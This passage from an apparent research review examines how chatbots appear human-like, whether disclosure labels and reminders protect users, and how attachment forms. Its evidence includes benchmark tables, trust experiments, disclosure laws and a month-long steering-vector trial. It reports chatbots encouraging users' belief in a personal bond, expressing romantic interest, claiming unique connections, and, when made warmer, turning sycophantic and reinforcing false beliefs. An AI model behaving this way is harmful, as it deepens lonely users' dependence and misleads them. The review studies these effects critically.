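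For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in turns 2 to 5. Many tests use only one question and one answer, so they would miss these later appearances. Once a model had produced a human-like behaviour, its next reply was also more likely to contain one, and this was clearest for the rarer kinds, such as claims to have a body. This is roughly what one would expect from a system that continues the text in front of it, since a claim to have gone to a party last week fits a conversation in which the chatbot has already said it goes to parties.

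Ibrahim and colleagues then tested whether these behaviours affect real people. They asked 1,101 adults to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to produce many of the behaviours and the other few. People rated the first version 4.0 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25, and they described the first in language that better suits a person. The behaviours therefore do make a chatbot seem more human, but the version with few of them still scored above the middle of the scale. This suggests that much of the impression comes from fluent conversation itself and would remain if a developer removed every behaviour on AnthroBench's list.

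### Chatbots of 2026

Tests of newer models show larger differences between companies. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that were free to the public in April 2026. A language model played one of four invented users, such as Ray, a recently widowed retiree who begins with small talk. In some conversations, the user gradually began to treat the chatbot as a person over up to 12 turns, and kept going even if the chatbot resisted. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (maintained a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraged the user).

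The models' average scores for accepting human qualities that the user attributed to them were 0.05 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.15 for two versions of GPT-5, 0.55 and 0.70 for two Gemini models, and 0.65 and 0.83 for two Grok models. These averages are low partly because they include conversations in which the user didn't press the point. When the user did, some replies accepted these qualities to a great extent. In Ray's tenth exchange with Gemini 3 Flash, the reply assured Ray that "you are never 'gone' from my perspective".

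The judge was a Claude model, so it might have favoured other Claude models. A second judge, from OpenAI, ranked the eight models in almost the same order by overall score, but its highest score was 2.4 times its lowest, compared with 7.1 times for the first judge. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the gap. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2026) tested five slightly older models on single messages instead of conversations and also found a Claude model the least anthropomorphic.

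*DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, covers some of the stronger relational cues. It includes old and new models, so their results can be compared.

| Model | Romantic interest | Friendly affection | Claims of a unique connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.2% | 24.8% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 42.1% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1% | 10.2% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.1% | 40.8% | 6.9% |
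| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 38.8% | 12.0% |

OpenAI's rates rose from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, then fell well below the GPT-4 Turbo level. Google's rates for romantic interest and friendly affection barely changed between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but claims of a unique connection fell from 21.5% to 12.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 does worse here than the Claude models do in CoMPASS, with about as much friendly affection as GPT-4o. A model's replies may reject the idea that it is a person and still express a lot of fondness.

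Milder relational cues, such as empathy and validation, remain common across models. Kwok and colleagues applied AnthroBench's definitions to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and to people who had given emotional support in an existing collection of written conversations. All eight models scored higher than the people on both empathy and validation. The human supporters sometimes just asked a factual question, such as what score someone had got in a test. In *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), every model except GPT-5.5 scored between 3.45 and 3.86 for empathy with one set of simulated users. GPT-5.5 scored under 2 because many of its replies were refusals or attempts to get on with a task.

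### Where the cues come from

The first source of human-like features is the text from which models learn. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Gros, Li and Yu of dialogues commonly used for training. In about a fifth of them, someone mentioned an experience, such as crying at a film, that would count as anthropomorphic if it came from a machine. A model that has learned only to continue such dialogues will sometimes produce the same claims.

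Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training. One common method is to collect people's preferences between replies and make the preferred kind more likely. Kirk and colleagues point out that these preferences usually come from single, short interactions, which is when a warm, sociable model is most appealing. In their own trial the appeal faded over the following weeks, but a developer who collects only first impressions wouldn't find that out. A chatbot can come to act like a friend without anyone deciding that it should, because people who compare two replies tend to choose the friendlier one.

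Post-training can also remove cues. Developers of general-purpose assistants usually train them to deny being human or sentient. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this combination of adding and removing cues explains why the 2024 profiles were similar, with widespread friendliness but few claims about a family or childhood. The newer results from CoMPASS also fit this explanation, since small and large models from the same company behaved alike, while models of similar size from different companies did not. Singh and colleagues conclude that post-training matters more than size. But because most of the variety within each company comes from only two models, they can't rule out other things that a company's models share, such as their original training text.

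Some of a chatbot's character is deliberate, and users notice when it changes. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports that people in relationships with chatbots found GPT-4o humorous and spontaneous in a way that its successor, GPT-5, was not. They described Grok's manner as that of a "frat-boy", often with displeasure. Some moved their companion to another company's model by carrying over its traits, as if the character were separate from the software.

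Making a chatbot's manner warmer can also change what it says. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, models trained to be warmer were about 40% more likely than the originals to reinforce users' false beliefs, and the effect was strongest when the user's message expressed sadness. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model from its coldest setting to its most relationship-seeking, its score on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose from 37% to 89%.

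Companies have commercial motives for making chatbots seem human. Díaz and colleagues explain that developers add human-like features because they believe people prefer systems that communicate the way people do. The ten-country study supports that belief, since three-quarters of its participants wanted an even more human-like chatbot. Public Citizen suspects that companies want to sell more to customers who trust the chatbot. Neither motive seems to determine how human-like a chatbot is, since companies in the same market differ so much. Some features may not be deliberate. In focus groups that Díaz and colleagues held with 30 American technology workers in late 2023, participants had competing ideas of what "humanlike" meant and little guidance on its risks.

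Chatbots' replies became more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released in that period, collected one reply per prompt from each model, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). At that rate, they would rise by about a fifth of the scale in two years.

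The trend depends on a single judge and only one attempt by each model at each prompt, and the sample gives a little-used model as much weight as ChatGPT. The data also end in 2025. The fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 in DelusionEval suggests that at least one large company has since reduced some of these behaviours.

### Adding cues on purpose

In a second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested whether adding human-like cues to a chatbot changes what people do as well as how they rate it, as it should if the cues are dangerous. The study included 2,400 people, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. All of them knew they were talking to an AI system and used GPT-4o, but with different instructions.

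The researchers varied the chatbot's presentation and its sociability independently. The human-like chatbot had a human emoji and a local first name (Alex in English), wrote informally, and varied its response speed and message length. The machine-like one had a robot emoji and answered quickly in a neutral, consistent style. The sociable chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the less sociable one kept to facts and tasks. Combining these gave four versions, and the researchers randomly assigned one to each person. The table shows how much more human-like people rated each version, on a five-point scale, than the version with neither human-like presentation nor sociability.

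| | Factual | Sociable |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine-like presentation** | baseline | +0.181 |
| **Human-like presentation** | +0.204 | +0.386 |

The combined effect is almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, so neither kind of cue seems to have strengthened the other. It is about a tenth of the scale's length. This is half as large as the difference in AnthroBench's experiment, perhaps because that experiment used a more extreme contrast and longer conversations. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence did not change significantly.

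To measure trust, the researchers gave each person 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return. Someone who trusts the chatbot should send more. People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most human-like version as to the least, and the data rule out a difference larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, which most researchers would call small.

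People who used the most human-like version engaged more. According to the paper's text, they sent more messages, by a quarter of a standard deviation, but the chart plots message length, so it isn't entirely clear which of the two rose by that amount. The chatbot also wrote more in this version, which may have encouraged people to do the same.

The human-like cues made the chatbot seem more human but did not make people trust it more. This counts against a simple account of risk in which people trust a chatbot because it seems human, and the misplaced trust then harms them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust depends on whether people think a system is competent and shares their goals, and the cues changed neither belief. The game may also have discouraged trust, because participants learned that the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points. People might still trust the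 same chatbot with a secret or take its medical advice.

The effects may also differ between countries in ways the averages don't show. In Brazil, human-like cues made people more willing to use the chatbot again and more inclined to see it as a friend, and people reported trusting it more. In Japan, the version with human-like presentation but no added warmth had the opposite effect on all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on culture, and argue against uniform restrictions.

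That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The study compared three versions with the baseline on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. About five of those would look significant by chance even if the cues had no effect. With about 100 people per version in each country, the study could reliably detect only effects of 0.4 standard deviations or more. The overall effect on engagement was smaller than that, so a country with no significant result may have had too few participants to show one. The evidence for the pooled result on trust is much stronger than the evidence for a difference between Brazil and Japan.

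The conversations were also low-stakes. People chatted briefly, by text, about everyday subjects such as food, with a chatbot that had no commercial aim and was not allowed to claim human qualities. Nobody was relying on it for anything. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say the results may not hold for medical or financial advice, emotional support in a crisis, voice, or repeated use. Human-like cues didn't increase trust in these chats, but it would be risky to extend that finding to someone who talks to a companion app every night.

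## Whether knowing it is a machine protects the user

Nearly everyone in the experiments on human-like cues knew they were talking to software, and many rated it human-like anyway. Several laws nevertheless require companies to tell people that a chatbot is a machine. Users may need protection from the belief that the system is human, the belief that it has feelings, or their own emotional response to it, and a notice can help with one of these without affecting another.

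### Two beliefs and a feeling

Without a notice, people often fail to recognise a machine. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled test in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a persona, for a human in 73% of conversations. Those judges were trying to spot the machine, unlike a customer asking about a late parcel. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 359 German students were told they would exchange messages live with another student. The replies had been written in advance, about half of them by a language model. The researchers excluded only six people for doubting that the exchange was live.

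A clear notice that a chatbot is an AI should convince most people that they aren't talking to a human, although some of ELIZA's users were hard to persuade. It does less to change the belief that the chatbot has feelings, because the 17% of Americans who think some current AI systems are sentient already know that those systems are AI.

People can respond emotionally to a chatbot without believing that it is a person or that it has feelings. A nurse might tell a chatbot about her night shift every morning on the bus home, knowing that it is a program and feels nothing. If the company then retired the model, she could be sad on the bus for weeks without being mistaken about what the chatbot was. People also miss houses they have moved out of, and reminding them that a house has no feelings would not change that.

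*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a Reddit post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one AI companion over more than a year, while isolated and stressed. An update then made the companion colder and more distant. The user recognised that it was not human but still felt rejected and manipulated, grieved, and stopped using it altogether.

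### Why the feeling can survive the knowledge

One explanation is that the response is automatic. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched a short film of moving triangles and circles and described a story of pursuit, fear and escape, though they presumably knew that shapes have no feelings. Freire and colleagues suspect that fluent language works similarly, so people may respond to a computer as if it had a mind even when they know it is a computer. This is the mindless response that Nass and Reeves described. If the response is automatic, users may believe a reminder that the chatbot is a machine and still respond to it as a person, just as one line in an optical illusion still looks longer to people who know that the two are equal.

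Another explanation is make-believe, which Shevlin calls playful attribution. Users who say good night to a character may be like people who cry at a film. If so, they already know the character is a machine, and reminding them would only spoil the make-believe.

Philosophers disagree about whether treating a chatbot's behavior as role-play protects the user. In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed describing a chatbot as a system playing a role. They called this an "antidote to anthropomorphism" because it lets people talk about what the character wants without attributing desires to the software. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, argue that role-play itself misleads users. They imagine a popular entomology teacher whose school assigns him a course on the history of music. He plays the clarinet,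 speaks with confidence and answers vaguely but plausibly, and he and his students together create the false impression that he is an expert. A chatbot that plays a therapist can gain unearned authority in the same way, because the user gives it the trust that normally goes with the role.

The two positions are partly compatible. Shanahan and his co-authors offer a way to describe a chatbot from outside, while Ferrario, Termine and Facchini are concerned with users who are taking part in the role play. The comparison with films also fails for these users, because a film ends after two hours and doesn't advise its viewers about their personal lives.

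A third explanation is that users are unsure whether a chatbot can think or feel. Descartes held that using words appropriately in endlessly varied situations was the only reliable outward sign of thought, and that no machine could do it. As Freire and colleagues note, language models are among the first machines to come close, so a fairly sensible old rule of thumb no longer works. Someone who apologises to a chatbot in case it minds is neither pretending nor confused. Telling her that the chatbot is not human doesn't help, because she is unsure whether something that isn't human could mind.

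These explanations may apply to different users, but they predict different results when researchers change only what people believe about the source of a message. Labeling the message as AI-written should have no effect on a fully automatic response, but it should eliminate a response that depends entirely on believing that someone cares.

### The same reply under two labels

People find a reply somewhat less empathic when they are told that a machine wrote it. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people in total. In the first, 725 participants described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute and read a reply written for them. A language model wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs and told the others that an AI had. Those who were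 told it was a person rated the reply as more empathic, by 0.34 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen participant from the "human" group would give a higher rating than one from the "AI" group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

Across the nine studies, replies labelled as human also seemed more supportive and left people with more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. This makes sense if people think that a machine can understand what happened to them but can't be sorry about it. The label had less effect when participants suspected, unprompted, that the supposed human had used AI.

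Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with a newer model and 272 people and found a slightly larger effect. But participants who knew that AI had written their reply still rated its empathy above 8 out of 10 on average. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people also found medical advice less empathic and less reliable when it was labelled as written by AI, and they rated it no better when it was labelled as written by a human and an AI together.

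| Study | People compared | Rating | Advantage of the human label, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | 725 | Empathy | 0.34 |
| Zhao | 272 | Empathy | 0.47 |
| *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* | 700 | Empathy | 0.27 |
| Kleinert and colleagues | 334 | Closeness | about 0.24 |

Someone can judge a reply empathic without being moved by it. Feeling heard is closer to an emotional response. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, varied both who wrote a message and who its recipient thought had written it. AI messages made people feel more heard than human messages did, but an AI label made them feel less heard. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects cancelled out when the labels were true, so people felt equally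 heard by a person and by a machine they knew to be a machine. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* found a similar pattern in answers to medical questions. The real author and the supposed author affected the ratings independently, and chatbot answers that readers thought a doctor had written were rated highest.

The AI label therefore counts against a reply, but good writing can make up for it. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) labelled every reply truthfully in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In one of their studies, 196 American students imagined sad or painful events, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. After each one, they chose a reply from a pile marked "human" or a pile marked "AI". The replies they knew to be from AI made them feel more heard than the human replies did, by 0.84 points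 on a seven-point scale.

Much of that advantage seems to have come from weak human replies, which undergraduate research assistants had written. With better human replies, some of them by trained crisis responders, the difference fell to 0.21 points among 195 students. People also rated only the replies they had chosen, and they may have chosen AI when they expected to like it. Neither problem easily explains why students in the first of these two studies rated the AI as having put more effort into its replies than the humans had, though they knew it was an AI. They may have meant that the replies were longer or more detailed. But a program produces a paragraph in seconds, so the rating suggests that knowing the source doesn't stop people from judging a reply by human standards.

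### Growing closer to a known machine

Those experiments used single replies, whereas Kleinert and colleagues studied something closer to the start of a friendship. Students answered eight increasingly personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory, and read their partner's answer after each. They rated their closeness to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from barely touching to almost completely overlapping. The comparison of labels included 334 students. Language models had written half of the partners' answers, in the voice of invented students, and real people had written the rest.

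Students who thought their partner was an AI had an average closeness score of 3.72 at the end, compared with 4.17 for those who thought their partner was human. But closeness grew in both groups, by 1.03 and 1.21 points respectively. Subtracting that growth from the final scores shows that more than half of the gap existed before the personal questions began, when students had read only their partner's name, age, home and field of study. The AI label seems to have reduced initial closeness more than it slowed the growth of closeness once students were exchanging confidences.

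The label also made people write less (182 words against 198), and those who wrote more felt closer. The researchers suggest that people make less effort with a machine and so get less out of it. The title's claim that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human" goes further than the data, because the label's effect on the AI's advantage over human writers was not statistically significant. In *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot*, which also looked at closeness, Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026) conclude that the perceived quality and human-likeness of the responses shaped people's reactions.

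An AI label can make a message more comforting. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, asked 600 American workers to imagine arriving late at a university bookshop and played them a recording of a rude supervisor. Participants wrote about how this made them feel, then heard the same supportive message, which some thought came from a co-worker and others from an AI system. The AI group worried less about what the supporter thought of them (3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale) and reported less anxiety (3.19 against 3.73) and less stress (2.97 against 3.39). In another study with 1,099 people, messages labelled as AI had the same advantage over messages from a stranger on a support line, so embarrassment at facing a colleague can't explain the effect.

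Both studies use data from 2021, and people may expect more judgement from today's chatbots. The event was also imaginary and fairly minor. Still, the result suggests that labelling a chatbot as a machine may not keep users emotionally distant. A teenager who is ashamed of something may confide in a chatbot because she knows that nobody is there to think less of her.

### Warnings, literacy and reminders

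The best-tested way to tell people they are talking to a machine is a label before a single conversation. Developers also print warnings under the chat window, schools teach how language models work, and some laws require reminders during use. Researchers have proposed many such measures and tested few of them. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) lists interventions meant to make text systems less human-like and records whether their proposers measured the effects. One 2023 proposal was to replace "I" with "language models" and mention the training data. Its proposers did not measure whether this changed how people saw the system or reduced harm to them. In *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies of the ethics of human-like chatbots and found little empirical work that leads to concrete guidance for designers or regulators.

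According to a post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is unlikely to protect people from seeing a mind in the program. That warning is about accuracy, and a person who double-checks every fact a chatbot gives them can still be in love with it. The post suggests borrowing techniques that researchers use against misinformation, with the caveat that even these may not overcome such a deep tendency.

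The case for AI literacy rests mostly on the three-factor theory, since lessons would give people something better than a human to compare a chatbot with. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) provides some evidence that explanations matter, because it shows that the way someone introduces the technology affects the abilities people see in it. But the ten-country study found that heavy and light users of AI rated a chatbot about equally human-like, so experience alone doesn't seem to make chatbots seem less human. Even good teaching would act mainly on beliefs, and a person who understands how a chatbot works could still miss it.

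Repeated reminders that the user is talking to a chatbot have attracted the most criticism. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, argued against them in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, one of their arguments is that reminders will do little for people who knowingly choose to talk to a chatbot, since they have no false belief to correct.

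They also argue that reminders may hurt users. Someone who turns to a chatbot because she has nobody else learns nothing from being told that it isn't a person, and the reminder may make her feel lonelier just when she is looking for comfort. Campos-Castillo also mentions a young person who, in a final message before dying by suicide, expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. On this view, stressing that the chatbot belongs to a different world could be dangerous for someone in that state. The risk probably depends on the subject of the conversation, according to another UW-Milwaukee release, and a reminder may do less harm when the subject is less emotional.

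This opinion paper reports no experiment in which reminders made anyone lonelier. A single message can't show what part, if any, a reminder played in a death. The bookshop experiments are partial evidence against the paper's argument, since people who knew their comforter was a machine felt better than those who thought it was a person. But those people knew from the beginning and had a small, imaginary problem, which is very different from being interrupted during a crisis. Another argument for reminders is that some users lose track of what they are talking to, and a company that never reminds anyone will leave them confused to spare the rest. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want researchers to find the best wording and determine how reminders affect emotional dependence. A trial that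 randomly assigned lonely users of a companion app to different reminders, or to none, would provide stronger evidence than any of these arguments.

### Four sets of rules

Legislators have acted without such a trial. New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots that include reminders, according to the Milwaukee radio station WUWM (2026). Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is broader and covers any AI system that deals directly with people. China has Interim Measures for human-like interactive services, a detailed draft of which the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025. All four were in force in December 2026.

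| Rules | In force since | When the company must tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | At the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | If a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. Users known to be minors also get a reminder at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break |
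| China's Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | In the 2025 draft: at first use, at a new login and when the user shows signs of dependence, with a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | By the first interaction at the latest, unless it is obvious to a reasonably observant and well-informed person |

The European rule and California's rule for adults are meant to keep people from believing that the system is human. Experiments support this approach, since people can't reliably spot a machine by themselves, and telling them also makes its replies seem slightly less warm. But neither rule adds much for someone who opens a companion app on purpose, because that person already knows it is a machine. Europe's exception for obvious cases may even excuse the company from telling them.

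New York requires repeated reminders for adults as well as children. This makes sense if users become less aware during a long conversation that they are talking to a machine, or if being reminded weakens their attachment. The label experiments offer little support for the idea that reminders weaken attachment, since closeness grew among students who knew from the start that they were talking to a machine. The three-hour interval is also an odd choice. A boy in California who talks to a companion for 40 minutes every night could go years without seeing a three-hour reminder, while another who spends one Sunday on a role-playing story would see several.

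The Chinese draft came closest to addressing the emotional response, because signs of dependence would trigger a reminder. It would have reached the people who most need help, but these include the isolated users whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to hurt. The instruction to take a break, which California also requires for minors, may be a better idea than the accompanying statement that the chatbot is a machine. It gives users something to do, and it could help even those who already know they are talking to a machine. The label experiments didn't test this instruction, so they don't show whether people would follow it or dismiss it.

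These notices don't have to cover whether the chatbot feels anything. That is probably wise, since a confident official answer would go beyond the science, but it means the notices do little to change a user's belief that a chatbot has feelings. Users' beliefs about AI consciousness can also change over four weeks of use, long after they have read the first notice.

### Where resistance is strongest

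Knowing that a chatbot is a machine has its clearest effect before the conversation starts. In three of the studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants chose freely between piles of replies truthfully labelled as human or AI, and picked the human reply 57%, 58% and 62% of the time. In the study with the best human replies, 72% of people chose humans in most rounds and 11% chose AI in most rounds. Rubin and colleagues also found that people seeking emotional engagement consistently preferred a human. A label lets people act on this preference, which is a good reason to require one even if it has little effect once the conversation starts.

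Some people also seem to resist more than others. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, students who cared more about the welfare of people and nature felt closer to partners they thought were human, but not to those they thought were AI. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation. The study excluded anyone with mental health problems or in psychotherapy, and all participants were students under 36. The experiments are therefore mainly evidence about healthy people meeting a chatbot for the first time, and very weak evidence about a lonely person who has used the same companion for a year. Preferring human company may not help that person if no one is available.

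The preference may not be stable. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that receiving emotional support from AI shifts people's preferences even when they didn't choose it. If so, someone who would once have turned down a chatbot's sympathy may feel differently after being offered it a few times, even if it was always labelled as coming from a machine.

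## How attachment to a chatbot forms and grows

Attachment to a chatbot can begin with a practical task. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot to check the grammar of her resignation letter and add that she is terrified of telling her boss. The chatbot corrects two commas, then asks what she is afraid will happen. Psychologists call this responsiveness. Research described in PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* found that responsiveness, meaning whether people felt understood and validated, was the key to bonding with a chatbot.

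A user answers a chatbot's question and mentions things she hasn't told her colleagues. The chatbot's next reply can then be more specific, which makes it seem more understanding, so she tells it more. Kleinert and colleagues saw closeness grow over exchanges like this even among students who thought their partner was an AI. *AI in Psychotherapy* also connects a chatbot's availability at any hour with a sense of reliability, and the way it adapts its answers to the user with a feeling of being known.

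After a few weeks she may be writing to the chatbot every evening and expecting a certain kind of reply. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* warns against judging such a habit by its frequency, because the same amount of use may be casual enjoyment for one person and the main way of coping with distress for another. She is attached to the chatbot, in the everyday sense, if losing it would make her sad, and emotionally dependent on it if she relies on it so heavily for support that doing without it is distressing.

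Real users may not go through these steps in order. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) uses a similar sequence of five stages, from using a chatbot as a tool to replacing human relationships with it, but tests its method on simulated users. Researchers have to follow real people over time to find out how attachment develops.

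### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction separates liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the desire to have it again. The two usually go together, but one can change without the other. Someone may enjoy scrolling through social media less each month and still reach for the phone every night.

The excitement of a new friendship fades as the friendship deepens, so falling excitement about a chatbot isn't in itself a bad sign. It is worrying when people want the chatbot more and more while getting less and less from it. Kirk and colleagues designed their trials to test whether a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot produces this pattern.

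### How the researchers set the dose

The simplest way to make a chatbot warmer is to give it written instructions, but users can undo these by asking it to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues instead changed the model's internal calculations with a steering vector.

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and recalculates them in a series of layers before it produces the next word. Call the list at one layer h. The researchers found another list of the same length, v, that pushes the model towards relationship-seeking replies, and added a multiple of it:

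h' = h + λv

The multiplier λ is the dose. The real lists contain thousands of numbers, but if they had only two, with h = (2, 5) and v = (1, −2), a dose of 0.5 would change h to (2.5, 4), and a dose of −1 would change it to (1, 7). The model continues from the altered numbers, and its replies become warmer or colder.

To find v, the researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. A training program adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the other more likely. They then applied v to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged.

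A separate group of 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the steering got stronger, while its replies stayed coherent. The researchers also simulated users who demanded that the model change its manner halfway through a conversation. Under strong steering, the model's manner shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4 points for models following written instructions.

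### A month of conversations

The two main trials involved 3,534 British adults and ran from April to June 2025. In the longer one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 reached the final session. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, a model with or without a memory of earlier conversations, and a type of topic. Some people discussed their own health, careers and relationships, while others debated British policy proposals with a model that always argued for them.

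The other 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the trials, so comparisons between a month of use and a single session are weaker evidence than comparisons between doses.

Participants rated their model from 0 to 100 after each conversation. In the first session, relationship-seeking models (the two positive doses) scored 11 points higher for engagement than relationship-avoiding models (the two negative doses). By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. About half of this change came from people finding the relationship-seeking models less engaging over time, and the rest came from people finding the relationship-avoiding models more engaging. The relationship-seeking models were no more helpful at any stage.

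Chatbots were most engaging and produced the most attachment at a warmth dose of 0.5. Both effects were weaker at the full dose, perhaps because strong displays of emotion and claims of lived experience put people off. The median commercial model released in 2025 scored about the same as a dose of 0.28, which is fairly close to the dose with the strongest effects.

Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress, and it was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models. Over the month, it rose by about 2 points a week on average, while the feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. Both changes were faster at higher doses.

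Kirk and colleagues interpret this as evidence that liking and wanting diverged, which is reasonable but goes a little beyond the measurements. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when the statement meant something different because there would be no next week. Sadness at an ending also isn't quite the same as wanting, since a person can be sorry that a holiday is over without longing to go back.

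The trial also asked people how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future, which comes closer to measuring whether they wanted it. After the month, those who had used relationship-seeking models rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to do so, adjusting for their answers at the start. A single session had no reliable effect. The ratings measured only intention, and the trial couldn't show whether people would have formed a habit on their own, because the researchers paid them by the hour and added a bonus for completing each week.

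The topic of conversation mattered too, sometimes more than the model's warmth. The table shows differences in points on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Personal topics compared with political ones |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
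| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with self-disclosure | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |

People who talked about their own lives came to rely on the model much more than people who discussed other topics, although they found it less helpful. The gap in self-disclosure between the two types of topic grew from 4 to 9 points over the month. Making an assistant less warm would therefore probably weaken attachment without preventing it, since people would still bring it their problems. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

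These averages hide different kinds of people. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and their separation distress rose or fell.

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who liked the model less but were sadder to leave it fit the pattern of dependence. The researchers estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also personal rather than political. They sorted people only by the direction in which their ratings changed, so someone whose ratings barely moved counts the same as someone whose ratings moved a lot. The 23% figure therefore doesn't show how many people had become dependent.

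### Saying goodbye

People can give ratings carelessly or out of politeness, so the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to their AI and finishing immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money.

Even so, 44% chose to say goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 66 points, compared with 36 among those who left without doing so, which suggests the Friday question measured something real. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness, but politeness alone wouldn't easily explain why goodbyes became more common with longer use.

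Goodbyes were most common with moderately relationship-seeking models, but also fairly common with the coldest one. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16% felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other models.

### Health, mood and beliefs about consciousness

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connections. The researchers combined the answers into separate scores for emotional and social health. Relationship-seeking models had no detectable effect on either. The estimate for emotional health was zero, with a confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so a noticeable average benefit or harm is very unlikely at this level of use. However, ten minutes a day is much less than the heaviest users spend, and most participants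 had not sought a companion.

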